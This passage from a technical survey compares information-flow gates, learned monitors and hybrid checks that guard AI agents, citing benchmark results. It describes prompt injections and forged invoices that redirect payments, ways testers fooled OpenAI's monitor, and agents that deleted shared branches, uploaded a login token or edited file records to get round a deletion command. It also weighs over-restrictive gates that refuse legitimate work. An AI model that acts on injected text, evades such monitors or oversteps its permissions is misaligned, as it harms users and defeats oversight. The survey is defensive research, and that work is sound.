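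Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything that depends on both kinds is untrusted. The other is the set of people who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, then a summary of both has the readers

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

The gate allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

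Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so to be safe, the gate has to give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. This is over-approximation again, now at run time. After the assistant opens one outside email, all its later calls count as untrusted, so it can't pay anything for the rest of the session, not even a bill whose details the employee typed in.

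Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed when nobody attacks:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the loss by hiding data from the main model. It stores an untrusted email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can still have a quarantined model summarise the email and then send the summary to a colleague without reading either, so its own context stays trusted. The travel tasks are an exception, because their rules block little and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's score on those tasks rose from 41% to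 68%.

Sometimes the main model needs information from an email to choose the next step. FIDES can then have the quarantined model answer a question with only "yes" or "no", such as whether any of the last three emails requests a meeting. A bare "yes" can't contain an instruction, so the policy may let the main model act on it. The version in the table did not use this feature. Security researchers call such an exception endorsement when it lets untrusted data count as trusted, and declassification when it lets secret data go to more people.

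Both repairs require someone to accept a risk. The attacker can still decide whether the answer is yes or no. If the question is "has Hartley withdrawn this invoice?", a forged email can produce a "no", and the payment goes out. A series of yes-or-no answers can also carry a lot of information, since twenty of them can distinguish more than a million cases.

With the rules on, no attack in the benchmark actually succeeded, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent without them. However, Costa and colleagues chose their labels by marking as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use, and a company has no such list. If a company labels its supplier register as trusted but suppliers can edit their own entries, an attack can come in through the register even when every check works correctly.

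FIDES also stops only direct flows of data. If the assistant emails only the suppliers on a confidential list, a supplier who gets an email learns that it is on the list. To prevent this, the gate would have to forbid almost every outside message once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues decided was too restrictive.

### Permissions for a single task

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a new set of rules for each task, based on the user's request. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows.

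In one example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting messages. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Amazon uses to analyse access policies, then compares the old rules with the new ones. If the new rules allow more, somebody has to approve them. If they only remove permissions, for example by limiting Slack messages to one recipient, they take effect immediately.

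Later the agent reads an email that tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model that writes the rules may follow this instruction and propose adding the email tool. But the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can turn it down. Only 6% of rule changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval.

The solver compares only what the rules allow, so it can't check whether they match what the user wanted. If the initial rules allow payment to any account, an attacker can get the agent to pay theirs without expanding the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies. The guarantee also covers only tool calls, so the agent can still give the user a false answer.

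ToolFence extends such permissions with a rule about where each sensitive argument may come from. If an employee asks the assistant to pay 100 dollars to the account in a particular bill, the permission fixes the amount, requires the account number to come from that file, and allows one payment. An email with a different account number then cannot redirect the payment, although a forged bill still could. The permission therefore lets untrusted data into the payment, but only the data that the user's request specified.

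When a legitimate step has no permission, ToolFence uses an isolated LLM judge to decide whether to add one. This keeps the agent flexible, but the added permissions are only as reliable as the judge. In a sample of runs, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

### What a verified gate assumes

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the core of a gate in Lean and proved properties of the code that actually checks the tool calls. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The gate tests whether the text came from the tool that removes private fields, whether the address matches a specific directory entry, and whether the agent has already tried to send it.

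A failed attempt also uses up the permission. This would be the safe choice for payments, because the company may not know after a timeout whether the bank received the order.

The components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold are called its trusted base. Agenra's includes a good deal besides the Lean code:

- Each tool does only what its declaration lists. In one test, a tool could delete more than it declared, and the gate let an undeclared deletion through.
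- The tool that removes private fields really removes them, and the directory has Alice's real address.
- Every relevant action passes through the gate, one call at a time.
- The Python code that translates the rules and passes on the calls is correct, and the agent can't tamper with it. Agenra doesn't isolate the gate from an agent that can run arbitrary Python.
- The rules express what the company wants.

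Even the language's inventors had trouble getting the rules right. Their original policy let the agent send Alice any public text, whether or not it came from the report. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. But the agent could still run an attacker's document through that tool and send Alice the result, so they needed another rule about the tool's input. The example had only six tools, and the gate enforced each version of the policy correctly.

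Changing the rules later can also have unexpected effects. Suppose the assistant has one permission to pay supplier B once, followed by another to pay supplier A once, and somebody widens the first to cover either supplier. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so a payment to A now uses up the wider one. The assistant can then pay A a second time but can no longer pay B.

Agenra can check whether every sequence of calls that used to work still works after a change to the rules. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 changes they wrote themselves, and it approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the other 30. Passing this check doesn't show that a change is safe. For example, raising a limit from one message to two preserves every old sequence but also allows a second message.

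### Do such systems restrict agents too much?

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan because of something it reads, such as a checkout page that requires logging in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four main models, even without an attack. GPT-4o completed 53% without a defense. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an older benchmark, need this kind of replanning.

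This is a serious result for CaMeL, and it happens because CaMeL writes its program before reading the page, so the program can't include a step that only the page reveals. But not all gates need a fixed program, and FIDES, Progent and ToolFence all let the plan change. DRIFT, which makes an initial plan and lets a validator adjust it, completed 30% to 37% of the AgentDyn tasks with three commercial models, which is still a large loss. The test also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, while several of these designs rely on a person to approve exceptions. In practice they might complete more tasks but interrupt users more often.

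Supporters also accept part of the loss on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who want to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action. They acknowledge that such an agent can't do arbitrary tasks, but a company that only wants its invoices paid may not need it to. Costa and colleagues report that most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. For an employee whose legitimate bill goes unpaid, this is still a false positive.

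The tool from Nikolaou and colleagues can avoid some refusals. When a program breaks a rule, the tool gives the privileged model the sequence of steps that breaks it and requests a new program. In the Hartley case, that sequence would show that the account number comes from an email. The model could then use the register instead, and the employee would never see the refusal.

A company can also decide in advance which ability its agent should give up. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an agent have at most two of these three in one session:

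- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with outsiders

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. David C recommends a related rule, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

The invoice assistant has all three abilities, so the company could split it into two agents. One would read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with a supplier number and an amount. The other would never see an email, and would pay the account listed for that supplier in the register. The company could rely on human approval instead, but people might approve payments too readily. Most of Anthropic's testers approved too readily, and Meta also warns of this problem.

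Splitting the assistant would not stop it from paying the bill the employee complained about on Tuesday, because every value in that payment comes from a permitted source.

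## The case for learned monitors and LLM judges

A learned monitor might stop that payment. The company can give the monitor the employee's messages along with each call the assistant proposes, and a language model can infer from "we're not paying Hartley until they fix this bill" that the assistant shouldn't pay Hartley yet. A fixed rule could block the payment only if somebody kept a list of disputed bills and had already added this one.

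People who favour learned monitors point out that agents often do harm by using a permitted tool on something the user never meant them to touch. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness.

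Rules about tool names are especially weak for coding agents, which do much of their work through the shell, a single tool that can run any command on the machine. Rules that match the text of a command can miss it if the agent writes the command into a script and then runs the script.

A monitor that considers the user's request can also avoid false positives. A force-push overwrites a project's shared history and can destroy a colleague's work, but it is the right action if the user asked for it. A fixed rule that ignores the request has to either allow both requested and unrequested force-pushes or refuse both. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI's monitor "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

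Supporters compare such a monitor with what users would otherwise do, which is often to approve nearly everything or switch the checks off, and they don't claim that it is perfect. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto. Kunsman prefers a monitor to no checks because the monitor compares each action with his request, but he still reviews every call by hand for production systems.

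### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the learned monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, each tool call goes through these steps:

1. The user's own permission rules apply first, along with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. Calls to the listed tools run immediately.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which records every change.
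3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This is an LLM judge, which at the time ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides. Only the final instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation.
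5. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Because of the last step, a false positive usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. In March, auto mode ended the run if no one could take over. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working.

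The classifier's instructions are in plain English. They include more than twenty things to block, such as mass deletion and switching off logs, a few exceptions, and a description of which systems count as trusted. The classifier must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and the classifier should read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order.

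Auto mode gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the results of its calls. The prose might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, and the results can contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives the call that sends the file but not the page, and the user's messages contain no request to send it.

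This protection has a drawback, as the forged Hartley invoice shows. The classifier would receive the account number in the payment call, but not the email or register entry it might have come from, so it couldn't tell a forged number from a real one. CaMeL's records are designed to make this distinction. Anthropic acknowledges the classifier's limitation and accepts it in return for resistance to injection.

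Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Adding the prose and the results made it do worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record let the agent's own account influence the verdict more. The classifier missed the fewest unsafe actions when it received only tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

The agent itself reads web pages and files, so Anthropic also runs the probe described in the first section on incoming text. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe and then make the agent produce a call that looks harmless to a classifier that never received the attack.

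An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which gets its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. Everything the second agent does would look authorised to the monitor. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the second agent starts, while the user's real request is still available for comparison, and reviews the second agent's actions again when it finishes.

### What auto mode lets through

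Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls:

| | Safe calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Unsafe calls allowed (52 real overeager actions) | Unsafe calls allowed (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both verdicts | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second verdict can only turn a block into an approval, so it can only reduce false positives and add false negatives. In 10,000 calls, it cuts the number of blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also more than doubles the number of overeager actions that get through, to about nine of the 52.

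Nine misses in a sample of 52 are compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the first verdict and choose the classifier's input, so the result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new cases.

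In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent tried to force-push. The classifier classified the force-push as destructive but treated the user's message as permission for it. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

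The same mistake could happen at the invoice company. "Deal with this week's invoices" sounds like permission to pay the Hartley bill, but the monitor has to decide whether it overrides Tuesday's complaint, and two careful colleagues might disagree about that.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can lift a block only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the name of the branch. The approval normally covers one action. Prohibitions are easier to express, and "don't push" is enough to make the classifier block pushes it would otherwise allow. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so a prohibition is lost if the message containing it drops out when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for users who need a hard guarantee.

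### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

Anthropic concedes that a user who carefully checks every action would lose some safety by switching to auto mode. It argues that few users are this careful, and its main evidence is the experiment with 1,053 paid testers described in the first section.

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor, for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Approving the dangerous command did no harm, because only the displayed text of the request had changed. Auto mode then judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, against the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

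| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the classifier judged the same commands, and the gap between them is much too large to be chance. This is good evidence that a monitor catches more *obvious* dangers than a bored person does. But the testers had no code of their own at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous and nobody had asked for them, so the classifier rarely had to decide the difficult questions of consent that caused most of its misses in March. The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

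Fatigue may only partly explain why the testers' refusal rate fell over a session. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through fifty requests may have been clicking fastest from the start. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

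In one of the tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier missed, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

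The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate for ordinary overeager actions could well be higher, since they can be harder to recognise than attacks.

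Anthropic ran or commissioned all of this work, and published it to explain why it was making its own product the default. It has since extended that default. According to its documentation, new interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, and the classifier normally runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. Soldani (2026), who checked the settings on 12 November, lists three exceptions in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that start with manual approval: non-interactive runs, organisations set up for the US health-privacy law HIPAA, and sessions where a settings file turns auto mode off.

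### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a learned monitor, but it reviews far fewer actions because Codex works in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can change and how it can use the network. Codex works freely within these limits. When it needs to do something outside them, a second Codex agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or refuses the action.

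Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without Auto-review, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. The monitor rarely blocked an action, but its 99% approval rate doesn't show whether its decisions were correct.

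OpenAI measured misses partly on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions. It missed 0.7% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but 9.8% once OpenAI included other kinds, such as those that tried to delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of these extra misses were not very serious, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the monitor's verdict.

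OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review doesn't examine what Codex does inside the sandbox, and it isn't meant to catch a model that hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect monitors of this kind to ever provide deterministic guarantees.

According to OpenAI's documentation, a user can override a refusal for one exact action. The monitor considers the override but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of refusal. Auto-review is optional, and the documentation lists the user as the default reviewer.

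### Training a guard on a company's rules

Auto mode and Auto-review are general models with written instructions. A company can also train a smaller model to enforce its policies, as Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) at AWS did in *AgentPolicyForge*. Their policies contain rules such as a $500 limit on transfers or a ban on opening other people's records. Every violation in their tests uses a permitted tool, so the model can't detect violations by learning which tools are forbidden.

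The training examples come from simulated workplaces with working tools and databases. An attacking model writes a request meant to lead to either a violation or a harmless action. An agent that doesn't have the policy responds with a tool call, and the system runs the call to record what it does. An LLM judge labels the call as compliant or not, and ordinary code checks whether the rule applies. The guard, an open model called Qwen3-14B, then trains on equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant examples. The cycle runs ten times, and after each round the attacking model can add successful strategies to its collection.

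The tests used new workplaces, some similar to those in training and others from groups that the training had left out:

| | Violations missed: similar / new groups | Harmless cases blocked: similar / new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy in its prompt, no guard | 14.8% / 13.2% | 8.8% / 9.2% |
| Guard before training | 19.6% / 17.1% | 3.6% / 2.0% |
| Guard after training | 8.2% / 7.9% | 7.5% / 5.9% |

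Training cut the misses by more than half, but it made the guard block two to three times as many harmless cases. On a separate set of longer records, averaging about 15 calls each, the trained guard blocked 12 of 18 harmless ones. A record counts as blocked after a single false alarm, so if mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of 7% per call would produce that result.

A policy gate also enforces rules like these well. One line of code can check transfers against a 500-dollar threshold without missing any violations, while the trained guard misses about one violation in twelve across all its rules. Shang and colleagues did not compare the two, and they agree that a company with a complete coded check can use it directly. They trained a guard because many companies have policies only as written documents. The guard can read a new rule as text, but it was tested on the same ten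 types of rule it was trained on, so it's unclear how well it would handle a new type.

### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) is the most serious challenge to auto mode's published accuracy. In April they gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague maintenance tasks, such as cancelling "stale" computing jobs in a range of ticket numbers, in simulated systems that listed jobs it was allowed to cancel next to jobs it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81.0% compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported a few weeks earlier.

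Part of the difference comes from file edits, which auto mode allows without review inside the project folder. The simulated systems kept their records in that folder. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the record of those files directly. All 51 unsafe edits of this kind went through, and a better classifier couldn't have stopped them because auto mode never sent them to it.

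But the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so on these tasks it did no better than chance. Ji and colleagues stress that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work in which agents sometimes went too far. They designed their own tasks to make the limits of the user's permission hard to find.

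Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain much of the result in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the same tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and to Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three monitors approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for certain tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the user doesn't specify whose files to delete, so no monitor could have known about this limit.

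Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to the user and to one part of the software. The monitors judged the same recorded actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved: before / after | Authorised actions blocked: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
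| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which neither stronger models nor extra information had consistently achieved. This is good evidence for the supporters' claim that a monitor can apply a limit stated in ordinary language, without anyone writing code. But the added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the answer key, and real users will often forget a condition. The sentences also helped the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with them, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

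The verdicts also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions under the original requests, Claude Code's monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Some misses remained after the users' limits were clear. In one set of verdicts, Codex's monitor rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. Other misses came from missing information. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. In a test of ten model settings with the limits stated, giving the monitor such results reduced its misses from 9% to 2%. Claude Code removes such results from its monitor's input to keep out any instructions planted in them.

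## The case for combining rules and models

CaMeL can trace an account number to an outside email, and auto mode's classifier can factor in Tuesday's complaint, but neither can do both. Supporters of combining the two approaches argue that rules and models fail in different cases, so each should be used for the decisions it handles well.

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that neither rules nor models are enough alone. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be delivering the summary its user wanted or leaking the document, and a simple rule can't tell which. A model may be able to, but attackers can fool it, and it fails unpredictably. Google's design therefore uses both. A policy engine outside the agent's model applies rules, which might block any purchase above $500 and require the user's approval for purchases between $100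 and $500. Other models check for planted instructions and estimate whether the agent's plan will lead to a bad outcome. The paper contains no measurements, and its abstract describes the design as an "aspirational framework".

What a combination can guarantee depends on which check has the last word.

### Fixed denials first, a model for the rest

In the simplest arrangement, rules run first and a model checks any action they don't block. The invoice company's gate would refuse a 3,000-dollar payment without approval, and no model could reverse that. An 840-dollar payment to Hartley would pass to the monitor, which could block it because of the complaint. The payment rule's guarantee still holds in full because the monitor can only add refusals.

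A rule that *allows* calls outright has the opposite effect, because the model never reviews them. Auto mode let through the 51 unsafe file edits this way in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

Google Chrome has an agent that reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several fixed checks on it. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, for example, code checks the site against a list and asks the user to confirm. If the agent's model writes a web address itself, code allows it only if the address is known and public, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker. A separate Gemini model also reviews each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach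 it directly.

### Static analysis settles the facts, a model fills the gaps

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and models before deployment to find out what an agent's tools can actually do. Like the file-writing tool in the first section, a weather tool could do something its description leaves out, such as sending a file of passwords with every forecast request.

A leak can also involve several tools that each look harmless on their own. In the paper's running example, a news tool reads a secret access token, saves it in memory that all the tools share, and uses it to log in to a news service. A second tool then copies everything in that memory to a server that stores user preferences and doesn't need the token.

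ACaM finds this leak as follows:

1. It maps the tools and the channels that carry data between them, such as files, network calls and shared memory. Rules label each channel public, internal or secret. A model also proposes a label, and ACaM keeps the stricter of the two.
2. Static analysis follows the data through the code. It finds that the news tool writes a secret into the shared memory and that the preferences tool reads it.
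3. Each tool has 19 standard properties, such as "reads a secret" and "may leak a secret". Static analysis fills in every property that the tool's own code settles, and locks it.
4. A model fills in the rest. It decides that the news tool isn't leaking its token by logging in with it. For the preferences tool, it answers that a leak occurs only if another tool puts a secret in the shared memory.
5. Ordinary code resolves such conditions across all the tools. The news tool does put a secret there, so the answer for the preferences tool becomes "yes". A settled answer never changes again, so this process has to end.

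The model handles questions about what code means. For example, code that branches on a user's role has the same structure as code that branches on a user's language, but only the role check controls privileges.

Santra and colleagues don't let the model change a locked fact, because the analysis gets its facts from the code and the model may make things up. Models also lose steps in long chains and tend to treat a tool's description as true, even when it is deceptive. If the model could change "reads a secret" to "no", a reassuring description might be enough to hide the password theft. The prompt tells the model to leave locked values alone, but ACaM doesn't rely on that instruction and derives the values again from the code after every model call.

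They tested ACaM on 24 agents whose properties they had labelled by hand. Fourteen of these were altered copies with hidden leaks. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a method misses things and when it reports things that aren't there, and recall counts only the misses:

| | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model only, best of 12 set-ups for each agent | 0.814 | 0.853 |
| Static analysis only | 0.934 | 0.936 |
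| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.991 |

Three of the 24 agents account for more than four-fifths of the gain from adding the model to static analysis, and two of those are versions of the same program. On one of them, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.98. On the other 21 agents, static analysis alone scored within 0.05 of the full system. This fits the claim that most properties can be determined from the code and only a few need judgment, but it also means the size of the gain depends on very few cases.

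Models working alone were good at naming the secret and the place where it left the agent, but they failed to give the complete route between the two 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. On 43 unmodified agents from public repositories, ACaM found 123 routes to running an attacker's code or exposing credentials. Santra and colleagues confirmed all 123 by hand and built working attacks for ten of them.

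The lock doesn't cover the whole process. Before the analysis runs, the model that reviews the channels can strike a proposed one off the list. Afterwards, another model labels each suspicious path as real or a false alarm, so it can dismiss a path that static analysis found. ACaM can also miss leaks when the agent puts together a file's name at run time. It labels such files internal, because labelling them all secret would produce too many false alarms.

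### A model writes the rule, code enforces it

A model can also write a rule in advance and leave every later decision to code, as in Progent's permissions for a single task. Chrome's design does this with websites. For each task, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant and whether the agent may only read each one or also click and type on it. The browser can then block everything else. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe could read the recipe site and fill a basket at the grocer's, but it couldn't open the user's email, even if an advertisement led it to try. Chrome's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

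ACaM's model likewise writes rules for recognising data channels, such as a rule that a certain library call writes to shared memory. ACaM then applies these rules to the code, so a rule for a channel the model invented matches nothing and does no harm.

This arrangement keeps enforcement consistent, and someone can inspect the rule before it takes effect. An attacker who later takes over the agent can't use persuasion to get around it. But if the rule is wrong, the code enforces the mistake every time. For example, if the gating function wrongly adds the user's bank to the list, the agent can use the bank's site for the rest of the task.

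### A model sorts the analyser's alarms

Static analysers raise many false alarms, which a model may be able to filter out. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this on 433 alarms about software at the Chinese company Tencent, 328 of them false. Developers there spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm. The best method gives a model the conditions under which the suspect code would run and has it work out whether they can all be true at once.

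With Claude Opus 4, this method removed 94% of the false alarms and lost 12% of the real bugs. That would save roughly 50 to 100 hours of review but miss about 13 bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed 98% of the false alarms and lost 25% of the real bugs. Du and colleagues describe these recall figures as high. The trade may be worthwhile for ordinary bugs, but it would not be acceptable to a company that relies on its analyser to prove that no route avoids approval.

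Newer models have the same problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of them real bugs. They compared filters that let a model decide with their own system, EVIDENT, in which a static analyser decides. All of these results are with GPT-5.5:

| What decides whether to dismiss a warning | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) |
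|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier model-based filter | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT's static analyser | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, given EVIDENT's analysis | 98 | 4 |

A precise analysis of the whole Android kernel would take too long, so EVIDENT has a model write a small program that sets up only the code around a warning. The analyser then examines this program and dismisses the warning only if the error is impossible in it.

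The model can still cause a mistake by restricting the inputs in the small program too much. In one real bug, the driver checks that a number is at most 16 and then converts it from 64 bits to 32. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the check and becomes 17, which is too large for the memory set aside. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had both missed this bug. If the model's program limited the input to between 0 and 16, the analyser would miss it too. EVIDENT therefore gives every relevant number its full range and checks that the model's program hasn't narrowed it. When Li and colleagues let the model choose the ranges and turned off the checks, the system dismissed nine real bugs.

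The last row of the table shows what happened when a model was allowed to overrule the analyser. GPT-5.5 had the analyser's results and the source code, but it dismissed four bugs that the analyser had kept, three of them because it reasoned wrongly about integers. It didn't remove more false alarms either.

EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 7%, and its checks don't prove that the small program preserves every dangerous behaviour. Even so, the same division of work would suit tool graphs. The company could have a model look for a fact that would rule out an alarm about unapproved payments, such as the bank's 500-dollar limit, instead of asking it whether the alarm is real. Someone could then confirm the limit, add it to the graph and run the search again.

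### How the errors combine

Suppose a gate misses 20% of unsafe calls and blocks 1% of safe ones, while a monitor misses 10% and blocks 0.5%. If their errors are independent, the combinations work out like this:

| | Unsafe calls missed | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Either check may block | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% | 1% + 0.5% − 0.005% = 1.495% |
| Only both together may block | 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 28% | 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.005% |

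If either of two independent checks can block a call, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates, and their combined false positive rate is slightly less than the sum of their individual rates. Five independent checks that each block 1% of safe calls would together block about 4.9%. If the monitor can overrule the rule-based gate's refusals, a call that the gate stops stays blocked only if the monitor also refuses it.

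This matters most when the gate is sound for some rule, meaning it misses no violations of that rule. The combined miss rate for the rule then stays at zero if either check can block, however bad the monitor is, but rises to the monitor's 10% if the monitor can overrule the gate.

The 2% figure is probably too optimistic, because errors are rarely independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands can't be assumed to fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. The chance that both fail is

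p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the two average failure rates, θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates on a particular kind of demand, and the covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both.

Take 1,000 unsafe calls, of which 800 are plain and 200 are hard:

| | Gate misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
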